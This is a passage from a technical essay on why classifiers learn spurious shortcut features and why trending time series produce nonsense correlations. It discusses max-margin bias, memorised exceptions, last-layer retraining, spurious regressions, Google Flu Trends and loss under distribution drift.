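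The errors were concentrated among the exceptions, the examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. On new data the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and only about 30% of the time when it didn't. It had classified the training exceptions correctly by fitting their random noise, which doesn't help with new examples.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions, d the number of dimensions and B the scale of the shortcut (10 in the experiment). There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut's contribution to the output exceeds the stable feature's whenever

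- n > N₀ and 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n),
- B > C₂ √(d/k).

In words, exceptions must be rare, there must be plenty of noise dimensions for each of them, and the shortcut must be strong.

A rough calculation shows why such a solution can have smaller weights. Take 1,000 examples with only 10 exceptions. The stable solution has ‖w‖² = 1. The alternative puts a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut, which adds 0.01 to ‖w‖² and gives 990 examples a margin of 1. The 10 exceptions now have a margin of −1 and each needs another 2. In 298 dimensions their noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length of about 298. Setting the noise weights to

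> γ Σ yᵢ δᵢ, summed over the exceptions, with γ = 2/298,

adds about 2 to the margin of each exception. These weights contribute 4 × 10/298 = 0.134, for a total of 0.144, a seventh of what the stable solution needs. The noise weights also disturb the margins of the other 990 examples, so the real total is somewhat higher. The gain on the exceptions grows in proportion to d, however, while the disturbance grows only as √d.

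With about 100 exceptions, as in the experiment, the same estimate is 1.35, which is more than the stable solution needs. The theorem doesn't give the values of its constants, so it isn't clear that it covers the experiment that motivates it. Max-margin bias is a real mechanism, but something else, such as unfinished convergence, may have contributed to the failure in this experiment.

### Making the margins equal

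Max-margin training only requires the smallest margin to be large. Puli and colleagues show that, in the same setting, requiring all the margins to be equal rules out the shortcut if there are more training examples than dimensions. The only linear model with the same margin b on every training example then has weight b on the stable feature and 0 on everything else. Any weight on the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and there are too few noise weights to even them out.

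Several proposed losses encourage equal margins. One adds a penalty λ f(x)² to the log loss. Once a prediction is confident and correct, increasing the margin barely lowers the log loss but keeps raising the penalty, so the best margin is the same for every example. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, where each group is a combination of label and shortcut. In Waterbirds, a model distinguishes land birds from waterbirds in images where researchers pasted the birds onto land or water backgrounds. CelebA is the hair-colour task. In CivilComments, a model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

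| Training loss | Settings chosen using | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Log loss with penalty | group labels | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Log loss | class labels only | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Log loss with penalty | class labels only | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

The penalty helps on every dataset, though each figure averages only two runs, and the worst group still has an error rate of about 20% or more. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of these settings make training too unstable for margins to keep growing. This fits with *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, which found less reliance on shortcuts at high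 learning rates across many datasets, though it emphasises a different mechanism, confident mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that controlling margins can't be a complete remedy. They analyse linear networks trained on clusters of examples. With squared-error loss and cluster centres at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster k has magnitude

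> πₖ ‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ ‖μₖ‖²),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ its centre and σ² the average variance within clusters. Suppose the shortcut is right in two clusters with 45% of the data each and wrong in two with 5% each, and that all the centres have length 1. With a variance of 0.1, the large clusters get about 2.5 times as much weight as the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, they get only 2% more. As the penalty on margins becomes very strong, the decision boundary for log loss approaches the one for squared error, so this imbalance remains.

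The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' data, the stable feature always equals the label, so a linear model can give every example the same margin. Real birds differ from one another, and no linear function of their features gives them all the same margin.

### Geometric skew and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, had already found two separate mechanisms that make models fail on easy tasks. They started with a dataset with only four kinds of example, in which the stable feature is ±1, the shortcut is ±B, and every combination occurs. The max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, however rare the examples where it disagrees with the stable feature, because any weight on the shortcut would lower those examples' margin.

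Geometric skew arises when the stable feature isn't equally clear in all examples. Suppose a stable feature of yearbook portraits has the value ±1 in typical portraits, and the hairstyle has the value ±2 and agrees with the label. In a few exceptions the hairstyle disagrees, but the stable feature happens to be very clear, at ±5. (The numbers are invented.) For a girl, the two constraints are

> w_stable + 2 w_hair ≥ 1 and 5 w_stable − 2 w_hair ≥ 1.

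Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are 1/3 each, with ‖w‖² = 0.22, and they give every training portrait a margin of 1. But if fashion changes and a typical portrait has the opposite hairstyle, its margin is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the model misclassifies it.

I made the exceptions easy in this example, but Nagarajan and colleagues found a reason to expect something similar in real data. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, the norm of the weights grew with the number of images, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. A small group of exceptions contains few hard cases, so small weights on the stable features are enough to classify it. The classifier can then rely largely on the shortcut to classify the large group.

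Statistical skew comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. In the four-point dataset with B = 1, let a share p of the examples have an agreeing shortcut. With exponential loss and weights that start at zero, continuous gradient descent has an exact solution. The margins at time t are log(1 + 2pt) for the agreeing examples and log(1 + 2(1 − p)t) for the exceptions. The stable weight is half their sum and the shortcut weight is half their difference:

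> w_shortcut = ½ log[ (1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t) ] → ½ log[ p/(1 − p) ].

For p = 0.9, the shortcut weight levels off at 1.10 and never falls. Its relative importance declines only because the stable weight keeps growing logarithmically. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the stable weight is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and 0.06 at t = 100,000,000. The ratio approaches zero, its value in the max-margin solution, too slowly for this limit to matter much in practice. A ratio of 0.13 does no harm while the shortcut keeps its old scale, but if the shortcut later became eight times as strong, it would outweigh the stable feature.

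To separate the two mechanisms in neural networks, the researchers made a dataset with equal numbers of examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and exceptions where it didn't. They then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the original data, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

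A model can also fail when the feature that changes is uncorrelated with the label. In another test, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When all the test pictures were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. The drop was traced to a less visible correlation between the animal and the difference between two colour channels. A change of camera could plausibly cause a similar failure.

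### Which feature grows first

An older explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. In 2020, Shah and colleagues stacked a simple picture above a harder one, so that either picture alone determined the label. They found that networks could rely entirely on the simple one. Puli and colleagues object that learning one feature faster early on doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. Simplicity bias also doesn't apply to their own example, where both features are linear.

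Newer theory describes how an early lead can last. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, study a two-layer network in which the stable feature is perfect and the shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of the training data. If β_c and β_s are the strengths of the stable feature and the shortcut, the shortcut wins the early phase of training when

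> β_c³ < β_s³ (2α − 1).

With α at 95%, a shortcut about 4% stronger than the stable feature is enough, but with α at 60%, it has to be 71% stronger. The cubes come from the network's unusual activation function, z³, which amplifies small differences in strength. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition without the cubes, β_c < β_s(2α − 1), under which the shortcut has to be 11% stronger in the first case and 400% stronger in the second. The exact thresholds therefore depend on the model, but strength and frequency matter in both models.

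A network that learns a shortcut can still learn the stable feature. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a simple convolutional network learns both at once, with the feature more strongly correlated with the label growing faster at every step. Neither feature predicts the label perfectly in this theorem, so the likelihood optimum would also use both, as in the clothing and hairstyle example. The theorem explains how fast the network learns each feature better than it explains why training uses a shortcut when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly.

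*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly but is complex. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples. In the paper's two-layer network, the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially from the start. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, those examples contribute very little gradient, which leaves little to drive learning of the real rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy on them approaches zero, even with as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

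When exceptions make up a constant share of the data, the picture is more hopeful. In a simplified version of the dynamics for one neuron, the shortcut's output settles at log[(1 − λ)/λ], which for λ = 10% is the log-odds of a cue that is right 90% of the time. From there the stable feature grows at the rate

> 2λ(1 − λ) log[(1 − λ)/λ].

This rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, which is nearly 30 times slower. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned the rule but also kept the shortcut, in a separate set of neurons.

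### Memorised exceptions

Once a network has learned the shortcut, it is mainly the exceptions that drive it to learn anything else. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) argues that they stop doing so once the network memorises them. The paper uses data much like Puli and colleagues', with a shortcut that is right 90% of the time and five times as strong as the stable feature, and compares two versions.

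Without example-specific noise, the model first relies on the shortcut, misclassifies the exceptions, and then shifts to the stable feature, so it ends up classifying new exceptions correctly. With example-specific noise, the model can use the noise to identify each exception individually. The training loss still goes to zero, but the model misclassifies new exceptions because their noise is different. The theorem covers both cases in the limit of many examples, given enough noise dimensions and a strong enough shortcut.

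Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses predictions for examples a model hasn't seen. They train two auxiliary networks on different halves of the data, encourage each to rely on the shortcut, and use each to predict the other's half. After a calibration step, they add the logarithms of these probabilities to the main model's outputs during training. If the held-out prediction is already right, the main model has little left to learn from that example. If it is confidently wrong, as it tends to be for exceptions to the shortcut, the main model must use other evidence to correct it.

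On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1%, and on CelebA from 47.2% to 90.5%. Each training example's estimated effect on its own prediction was also smaller and more even across groups, as the memorisation account implies. The CelebA gain would be smaller if measured against the 72.8% that Puli and colleagues report for ordinary training on the same task. On CivilComments the improvement was 4.5 points when the validation data had group labels and less than one point when they didn't.

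### Stable features that the last layer underuses

A model that relies on the shortcut may still have learned the stable feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures (5%) show a bird against the background typical of the other class. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. On test pictures with plain grey backgrounds, the same model reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a model trained without any of the 240 mismatched pictures improved from 38.4% to 94% when the test backgrounds were made grey.

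Last-layer retraining keeps the trained network but fits a new final layer, which amounts to a logistic regression on the network's features, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. In a later replication, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.86% to 92.55%. On pictures of skin lesions without a coloured patch, accuracy rose from 64.38% to 85.84% for malignant lesions but dropped significantly for benign ones.

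The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have had useful features for recognizing birds. The stacked pictures from the simplicity-bias work are a better test because those networks started from scratch. When the simple picture agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training data, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. At 100%, this still worked for two of the three datasets, even though the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. It failed for the third dataset, where the harder picture was a car or a truck.

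Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the new data look unbalanced. Their evidence went against the explanation they expected, max-margin bias, because convergence to the max-margin solution was extremely slow and the smallest training margin predicted group accuracy poorly. The benefit depended instead on the share of exceptions in the new data. When that share was the same as in the original training data, retraining brought no improvement.

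Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that reach it, and the problem can also lie in earlier layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) finds that features from earlier layers often work better on shifted data than those just before the output. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examines separately how networks encode the shortcut and how they lose the stable feature, and finds that neither is confined to a single layer.

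### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models start with much richer features, which could reduce their dependence on shortcuts in a new dataset, but pretraining doesn't remove that dependence. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 spurious patterns on 15 models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they hadn't seen, but somewhat reduced their general performance.

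Fine-tuning can also leave an existing shortcut in place. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a model pretrained on ImageNet in which one component responds to the annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. The component responded to them in 123 images before the whole model was fine-tuned, and in 121 of those same images afterwards. Its response rate across all the images rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. If a hospital annotates its X-rays consistently, the annotations help to predict the labels there, and the training loss does not push the model to stop using them.

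For language models, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights into components ranked by size and removed the smallest. Across three models and four tasks, this reduced the accuracy gap between groups, by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. They regard the evidence as preliminary. If it holds up, part of the shortcut is in a different part of the weight change from most of the task, similar to LaBonte and Muthukumar's separate neurons.

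*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model's weights fixed and uses a second model to rewrite each input with a different value of the shortcut. It then averages the original model's predictions over the versions. The results approach those of models fine-tuned on balanced data. However, the paper proves that the best averaging weights depend on the training distribution, and that they generally can't be determined from the trained model and unlabelled test data. The method also requires someone to name the shortcut.

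### From curated datasets to later data

Puli and colleagues define a shortcut as a correlation that fails across times or places, but neither their synthetic data nor Waterbirds includes dates. In principle, the mechanisms also apply to data that change over time, because they operate entirely during training. A portrait classifier could learn to rely on pin curls if few students in its training data departed from the fashion, even if the rest of each portrait determined the label. The model would then fail when fashion changed, even though the relationship between the whole image and the label stayed the same and only the distribution of images shifted (a covariate shift).

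The stable feature can fit the training period perfectly on its own, so a better training method can avoid the shortcut without fitting that period any worse, which isn't possible when the shortcut adds information. More data from the same years may also help. In Puli and colleagues' setting, if the number of dimensions stays fixed, adding data eventually produces too many exceptions to the shortcut for the theorem to apply. Neither remedy helps if the period contains no exceptions.

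Recent labelled data are especially useful when they break the old correlation. Hill and colleagues' results suggest that fitting a new last layer to such data could restore much of the lost accuracy, if the network still represents the stable feature. This is an inference from group-balanced datasets, and it might not hold when the data change gradually over several years.

The size of the effect in data collected over time is much less certain. These experiments reverse or balance a correlation by design, while a real cue may weaken by only a few points a year. Many forecasting problems also lack a feature that determines the outcome. For example, nothing in a patient's record today determines whether they will return to hospital next month. In such problems, even the model that maximizes likelihood uses unstable features, and the training effects described here add to this reliance. The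 experiments above don't measure how much each of these two causes contributes to the errors of a model trained on one period and used in the next.

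## Correlations produced by trends and short records

Two unrelated quantities can correlate strongly for decades because both happen to drift over time. A model that predicts one from the other will fit the record very well and then fail when either changes direction. The hairstyle and background examples are different because those features had a real association with the label in the training data, even if it didn't last.

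### Nonsense correlations

*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gives the classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate and the Church of England's share of all marriages both fell, with a correlation of 0.9512. If the 46 years were independent and the quantities unrelated, the standard error would be 1/√46, or 0.147, so the observed value is 6.45 standard errors from zero. By the usual test, the odds against a correlation this large arising by chance are many millions to one.

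Yule still thought the correlation was a fluke, and he expected it to disappear with a much longer record. He found it absurd to suppose that the two variables were causally related, even indirectly, and the common reply that both were "influenced by time" did not satisfy him. The usual formula was therefore badly wrong, and he traced the error to its assumption that each year's value is independent of the last.

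He illustrated this with two sine waves of the same period, one a quarter-period behind the other. Their correlation over a whole period is zero, but over a very short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1. For windows shorter than the period, the most frequent correlations were always those furthest from the true value of zero.

Yule then drew random numbers from packs of cards and a bag of counters, and built three kinds of series from them. In the first, each value was a fresh draw. In the second, now called a random walk, each value was the running total of the draws. In the third, successive changes were correlated, which made the series much smoother. For each kind, he computed 600 correlations between unrelated samples of ten values. The share of correlations beyond ±0.8 was 0.7% for the fresh draws, 12% for the random walks and 58% for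 the smooth series.

These correlations arise by chance, but unlike other chance correlations, they also appear in ordinary held-out data. Suppose a developer fitted a model to Yule's even-numbered years and tested it on the odd-numbered ones. Each test year would lie between two training years with similar values, so the model would pass the test despite having learned a spurious correlation.

### Why longer records can make the test worse

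Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often a standard regression finds a relationship between unrelated random walks. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, regressed one walk in each pair on the other, and applied the usual t-test at the 5% level. The test should have found a relationship in about 5 of the 100 pairs, but it found one in about 75. The t-statistic (the estimated slope divided by its standard error) averaged 4.5 in absolute value, when it should have averaged 0.8.

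In a second set of simulations, the false-positive rate was 76% with one unrelated predictor and 96% with five. Together, the five appeared to explain 59% of the variance, even after the usual adjustment for the number of predictors.

Phillips worked out the mathematics in 1986, when, as Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, recounts, he found the limit distributions of these statistics. The main result follows from writing the t-statistic in terms of the sample correlation c and the number of observations n:

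> t = c √(n − 2) / √(1 − c²).

With independent observations of unrelated quantities, c shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n. This cancels the factor √(n − 2) in t, so t keeps the same typical size however long the record is. With random walks, c doesn't shrink, because a longer walk also has longer swings. Its distribution approaches a fixed spread, so t grows in proportion to √n. Scaling up from Granger and Newbold's average of 4.5 at 50 observations gives about 45 at 5,000. The usual test then almost always indicates a relationship, and the evidence for it appears stronger as the record gets longer.

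### Counting the same movement many times

The same error appears in the likelihood. For a straight-line model with normally distributed errors, adding a predictor raises the maximised log-likelihood by

> −(n/2) log(1 − c²).

For Yule's data, adding marriages to the model raises the log-likelihood of the recorded death rates by 54 nats, making them about 3 × 10²³ times as probable. The calculation multiplies 46 probabilities as if each year were separate evidence, but most of the variation over those years comes from a single slow decline in both quantities.

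The effective number of observations corrects for this repetition. Let r be the autocorrelation of a series, meaning the correlation between each value and the next, and suppose that correlations at longer gaps fall off as r², r³ and so on. If two unrelated series both behave this way, the products of their values, which make up the sample correlation, have correlations of r², r⁴, r⁶ and so on. In a long record, this multiplies the variance of c by

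> 1 + 2(r² + r⁴ + r⁶ + …) = (1 + r²) / (1 − r²),

and so the effective number is

> n_eff = n (1 − r²) / (1 + r²).

Granger and Newbold quote the underlying variance formula from Kendall. For two unrelated series of 20 observations, each with r = 0.9, the effective sample size n_eff is 20 × 0.19/1.81, or about 2.1. The average squared correlation between them is about 0.47, compared with 0.05 if the observations were independent.

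A longer record does help when r is below 1. At r = 0.9, 1,000 observations are worth about 105 independent ones. But the ordinary t-test remains unreliable, because its standard error is too small by the same factor at every length. At r = 0.9 that factor is about 3.1, which would produce a false positive roughly half the time. *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, by Granger, Hyung and Jeon, likewise reports spurious regressions between strongly autocorrelated series that are not random walks, regardless of the sample size.

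Overcounting weakens the checks that might have kept a useless predictor out. Significance tests and penalties for extra parameters compare the gain in fit with a fixed threshold, and a gain of 54 nats would pass any ordinary threshold. Overcounting doesn't by itself change the fitted coefficients, because multiplying a log-likelihood by a constant leaves its maximum in the same place.

A likelihood that models the dependence between successive errors avoids much of the problem. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, points out that these regressions usually leave clear autocorrelation in their residuals, the differences between actual and fitted values. A careful researcher would notice this and re-estimate with a correction. In his simulations of several typical cases, the correction brought the false-positive rate very close to its proper value. Granger and Newbold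 had doubted that the standard corrections would remove the problem completely, but they agreed that strongly autocorrelated residuals mean the equation is wrong, however well it fits.

In *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, Phillips defended regressions between trending series, arguing that one series can validly describe another even if the two are statistically independent. That may be right for the observed data, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect the description to hold in the next period.

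### Searching many candidates

Searching through many candidate series for the best match produces much stronger chance correlations than comparing one pair or a handful, especially if the series are autocorrelated.

Suppose someone compares 50 million unrelated candidates with a target series of 128 points. If all the values are independent, the best match will have a correlation of about 0.47. If every series has an autocorrelation of 0.9, the 128 points are worth only about 13, and the correlation of the best match rises to roughly 0.97. (Both figures assume that the candidates are also independent of one another, which real candidates seldom are.)

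### Google Flu Trends

Google ran a search of this size to build Google Flu Trends, the model mentioned earlier that estimated flu from internet searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the weekly share of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms, with a delay of one to two weeks. Google wanted an estimate within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, screened 50 million common search terms against 128 weeks of CDC data in each of nine regions, 1,152 data points in all.

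Requiring each term to fit all nine regions made chance matches less likely, but the regions were not nine independent tests, because winter reaches them all at roughly the same time. The top 100 terms included "high school basketball", whose season coincides with the flu's. The team added terms in order of score and kept the first 45, because that set best predicted held-out data. Performance dropped steeply at term 81, "oscar nominations". This automatic cut-off excluded the basketball searches, but it did not test whether the 45 terms above it were tracking flu or only winter.

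The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC data across the regions, over 42 later weeks that were not used to choose the terms. This is good evidence that the combined fit of the 45 terms was not pure coincidence. But flu came in winter that year too, so the test could not distinguish a model that tracked flu from one that tracked only the season.

The H1N1 pandemic separated flu from winter because it reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared how far doctor visits for flu-like illness rose above the normal seasonal level in the CDC data and in Google's estimates. Nationally, Google's model captured only 3% of the excess visits in the first wave.

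*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, gives some of the reasons. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the volume of the model's search terms, and people made fewer of these searches than expected during the pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC data closely. The model had learned from seasonal flu alone, and some of its strongest terms depended on features of seasonal flu that the new outbreak didn't share.

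For this wave, Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29, while Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The figures probably differ because Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media attention, when both searches and doctor visits may have jumped. Two weeks can determine the correlation when the record covers only a few months. Olson and colleagues' correlation is high even though the estimates missed the wave almost completely, because correlation measures whether two series move together, not whether they are the same size.

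Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one of about 160 terms, chosen using data that included the first months of the pandemic. The new model did well at first but then began to overestimate flu-like illness. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The estimate for the first week of 2012 was about 65% too high. The largest error came in mid-January 2013, when the model estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness and the CDC reported 4.52%.

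### Chance matches or changed behaviour

In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues argue that the system erred because heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season led worried people to search for flu terms. The system already filtered out short spikes in searches, which typically last three to seven days, but not a surge that continued all season.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. Coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 was probably at least as heavy, and the large proportional errors of 2011–12 came before the surge in coverage. They partly blame changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could have increased searches about flu without any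 more illness. That would be a concept shift, because the same volume of searches would correspond to less flu than before.

Copeland and colleagues' comparison suggests that the fitting method also mattered. For the worst week, retraining the same kind of model on data up to 2012 lowered the estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%. An elastic net, a regression that fits a separate weight for each term and penalises large weights, lowered it to 5.82%, which was still 1.3 percentage points too high. The old model had added up the terms' volumes, so a surge in one popular term could distort the total.

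It is hard to say how much chance contributed to the errors of Google Flu Trends, because Google kept the full list of search terms secret. The errors of 2011–13 were nearly all in the same direction, which fits a general rise in flu-related searches better than the failure of many chance correlations. The choice of terms played a larger part in the 2009 error, but even then most of the terms that failed had a real connection with seasonal flu. Testing so many candidate terms made chance matches possible, but the documented failures mainly involve associations that were real and then changed.

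The errors were autocorrelated, so one week's error helped to predict the next week's. Granger and Newbold had described this warning sign 40 years earlier. Google updated the model again in 2013, but its estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and they were not significantly more accurate than a forecast based only on the CDC's figure from two weeks before. When a series moves slowly, its recent values predict it well, so a model's close fit means little unless the model also beats a forecast based on those values.

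### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is differencing, or modelling the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing reduced the false-positive rate for random walks from 76–96% to 2–10%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply from 1947 to 1962. It had a corrected R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

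Differencing doesn't suit every series. When the simulated random walks also contained independent noise, the test on changes still gave false positives about twice as often as it should have. Differencing can also hide a genuine long-run relationship if the short-run changes are mostly noise. And it wouldn't have removed the correlation between basketball searches and flu, because both increase as winter begins, so their weekly changes are correlated too.

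Cointegration tests check whether two random walks have a long-run relationship. Random walks x and y are cointegrated if some combination y − βx does not wander off as they do. A common test fits β by regression and checks whether the residuals still behave like a random walk. In short records, it often fails to distinguish residuals that return slowly to their average from residuals that never return. It also offers little protection in a large search, since about 2.5 million of 50 million unrelated candidates would pass at the 5% level. Even when a relationship is real, passing the test does not show that it will last, because the test uses only past data.

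The third remedy is to fit the model on an early block of time and test it on a later one, as in benchmarks that split their data by date. This would expose many trends that had changed direction. But a test block that immediately follows the training block is not independent of it. If each block covers a fiftieth of the full period of Yule's sine waves, the correlation between the waves will have the same sign in both blocks 92% of the time, because it changes sign only every quarter-period. A longer gap between the blocks, or several later test blocks, makes a spurious correlation less likely to pass the test by luck.

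Testing on a later block also can't reveal a change that happens after the block ends. Google's first model passed its test on the 2007–08 season about a year before the pandemic, and the second model did well for nearly two years before the persistent overestimates began.

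## How a closer fit to one period can raise the loss in the next

A model that applies an old relation to a new period can give wrong answers because it relies on the wrong feature, or it can be too confident in its answers. Accuracy measures only the first fault, while log loss is sensitive to both.

Suppose the hairstyle in the yearbook example now gives the right answer in only two thirds of portraits, down from 90%. The old model's loss is then 0.690 nats, hardly better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Halving all its log-odds changes none of its answers but lowers the loss to 0.567, and the best rescaling gives 0.565. A model with up-to-date weights for both features would reach 0.520. Drift therefore leaves the old model's loss 0.171 nats higher than the up-to-date model's. About 0.126 of that comes from overconfidence and 0.045 from giving the hairstyle too much weight relative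 to the clothing. If fashion reverses completely, rescaling can't bring the loss below 0.693, because most of the old model's answers are wrong.

In medical data, a model can keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become less accurate. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, repeatedly fitted a model to earlier admissions to Polish intensive care units and tested it on the next group. It ranked new patients by risk as well as it had ranked the old ones. But in the last group, from 2016 to 2020, it predicted that 44.4% would die, and 40.5% did. The model overestimated the overall level of risk, but its predictions were not too extreme, so it was not overconfident in the sense above.

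Correcting the probabilities is easy with labels from the later period. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), using such labels removed 64–93% of the calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. But a lender wouldn't have those labels in time. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by a constant, is usually fitted to data from the earlier period instead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on satellite images, fitting the constant to clear ones. Under heavy cloud, scaling changed the calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403.

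### The price of a near-zero probability

Because log loss has no upper limit, overconfidence increases the loss most when events with predicted probabilities near zero occur. An event with a predicted probability of 0.0014 adds −log 0.0014, or about 6.6 nats, to the loss each time it occurs.

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.14% and it really happens that often, the average loss is only 0.011 nats. If the event's frequency then rises to 18.5%, the same forecast has an average loss of 1.217 nats, compared with 0.479 for a forecaster who gives the new frequency. Both forecasters would still answer "no" every time if forced to choose, and both would be right 81.5% of the time, so the difference in loss comes entirely from their confidence.

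### A network model that got worse as it trained

These two frequencies come from *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that generate changing networks, such as the network of emails between Enron employees. A string of zeros and ones records who is present in the network around one person at a given time and who is connected to whom. The model receives a summary of earlier snapshots and part of the current string, and assigns probabilities to the rest of the string. Its training loss is equivalent to log loss averaged over every order of filling in the string, so it splits into entropy and divergence as before.

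The researchers examined five checkpoints between 250 and 4,000 training steps, in three separate runs. The in-period loss improved by a factor of 7.8, while the loss on the following period rose 3.4-fold. After roughly 500 steps, every further improvement in-period came with a higher loss later. The fitted relation was

> later-period loss ∝ (in-period loss)^−0.605,

which means that halving the in-period loss multiplied the later loss by about 1.52. The fit was very close (R² = 0.9977), although five averaged points are not much evidence for a power law over other curves.

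In the largest version of the Enron task, the loss was 9.85 nats on data from the training period and 445.77 nats on later data. Changes in how often each person or connection appeared accounted for only 42.2 nats of the gap. Most of the gap came from relations between parts of the network, and between past and present, that no longer held. The model's overconfidence greatly increased the loss from relying on these relations.

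Besides log loss, Li and colleagues compared how often pairs of elements occurred together in real and generated networks. Across seven tests on four sources of data, the error was 2.2 to 34.3 times as large in the later period as in the training period.

### When further training hurts

To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues consider a single element with frequency p in training and q later. They represent training as a straight path from a prediction of 50% to a perfect in-period fit:

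> m = (1 − α)/2 + αp, with α rising from 0 to 1.

The expected later loss is −q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m). Its derivative with respect to m is (m − q) / (m(1 − m)), and m changes at the rate p − 1/2. Multiplying the two and setting m = p gives the slope at the end of training:

> (q − p)(1/2 − p) / (p(1 − p)).

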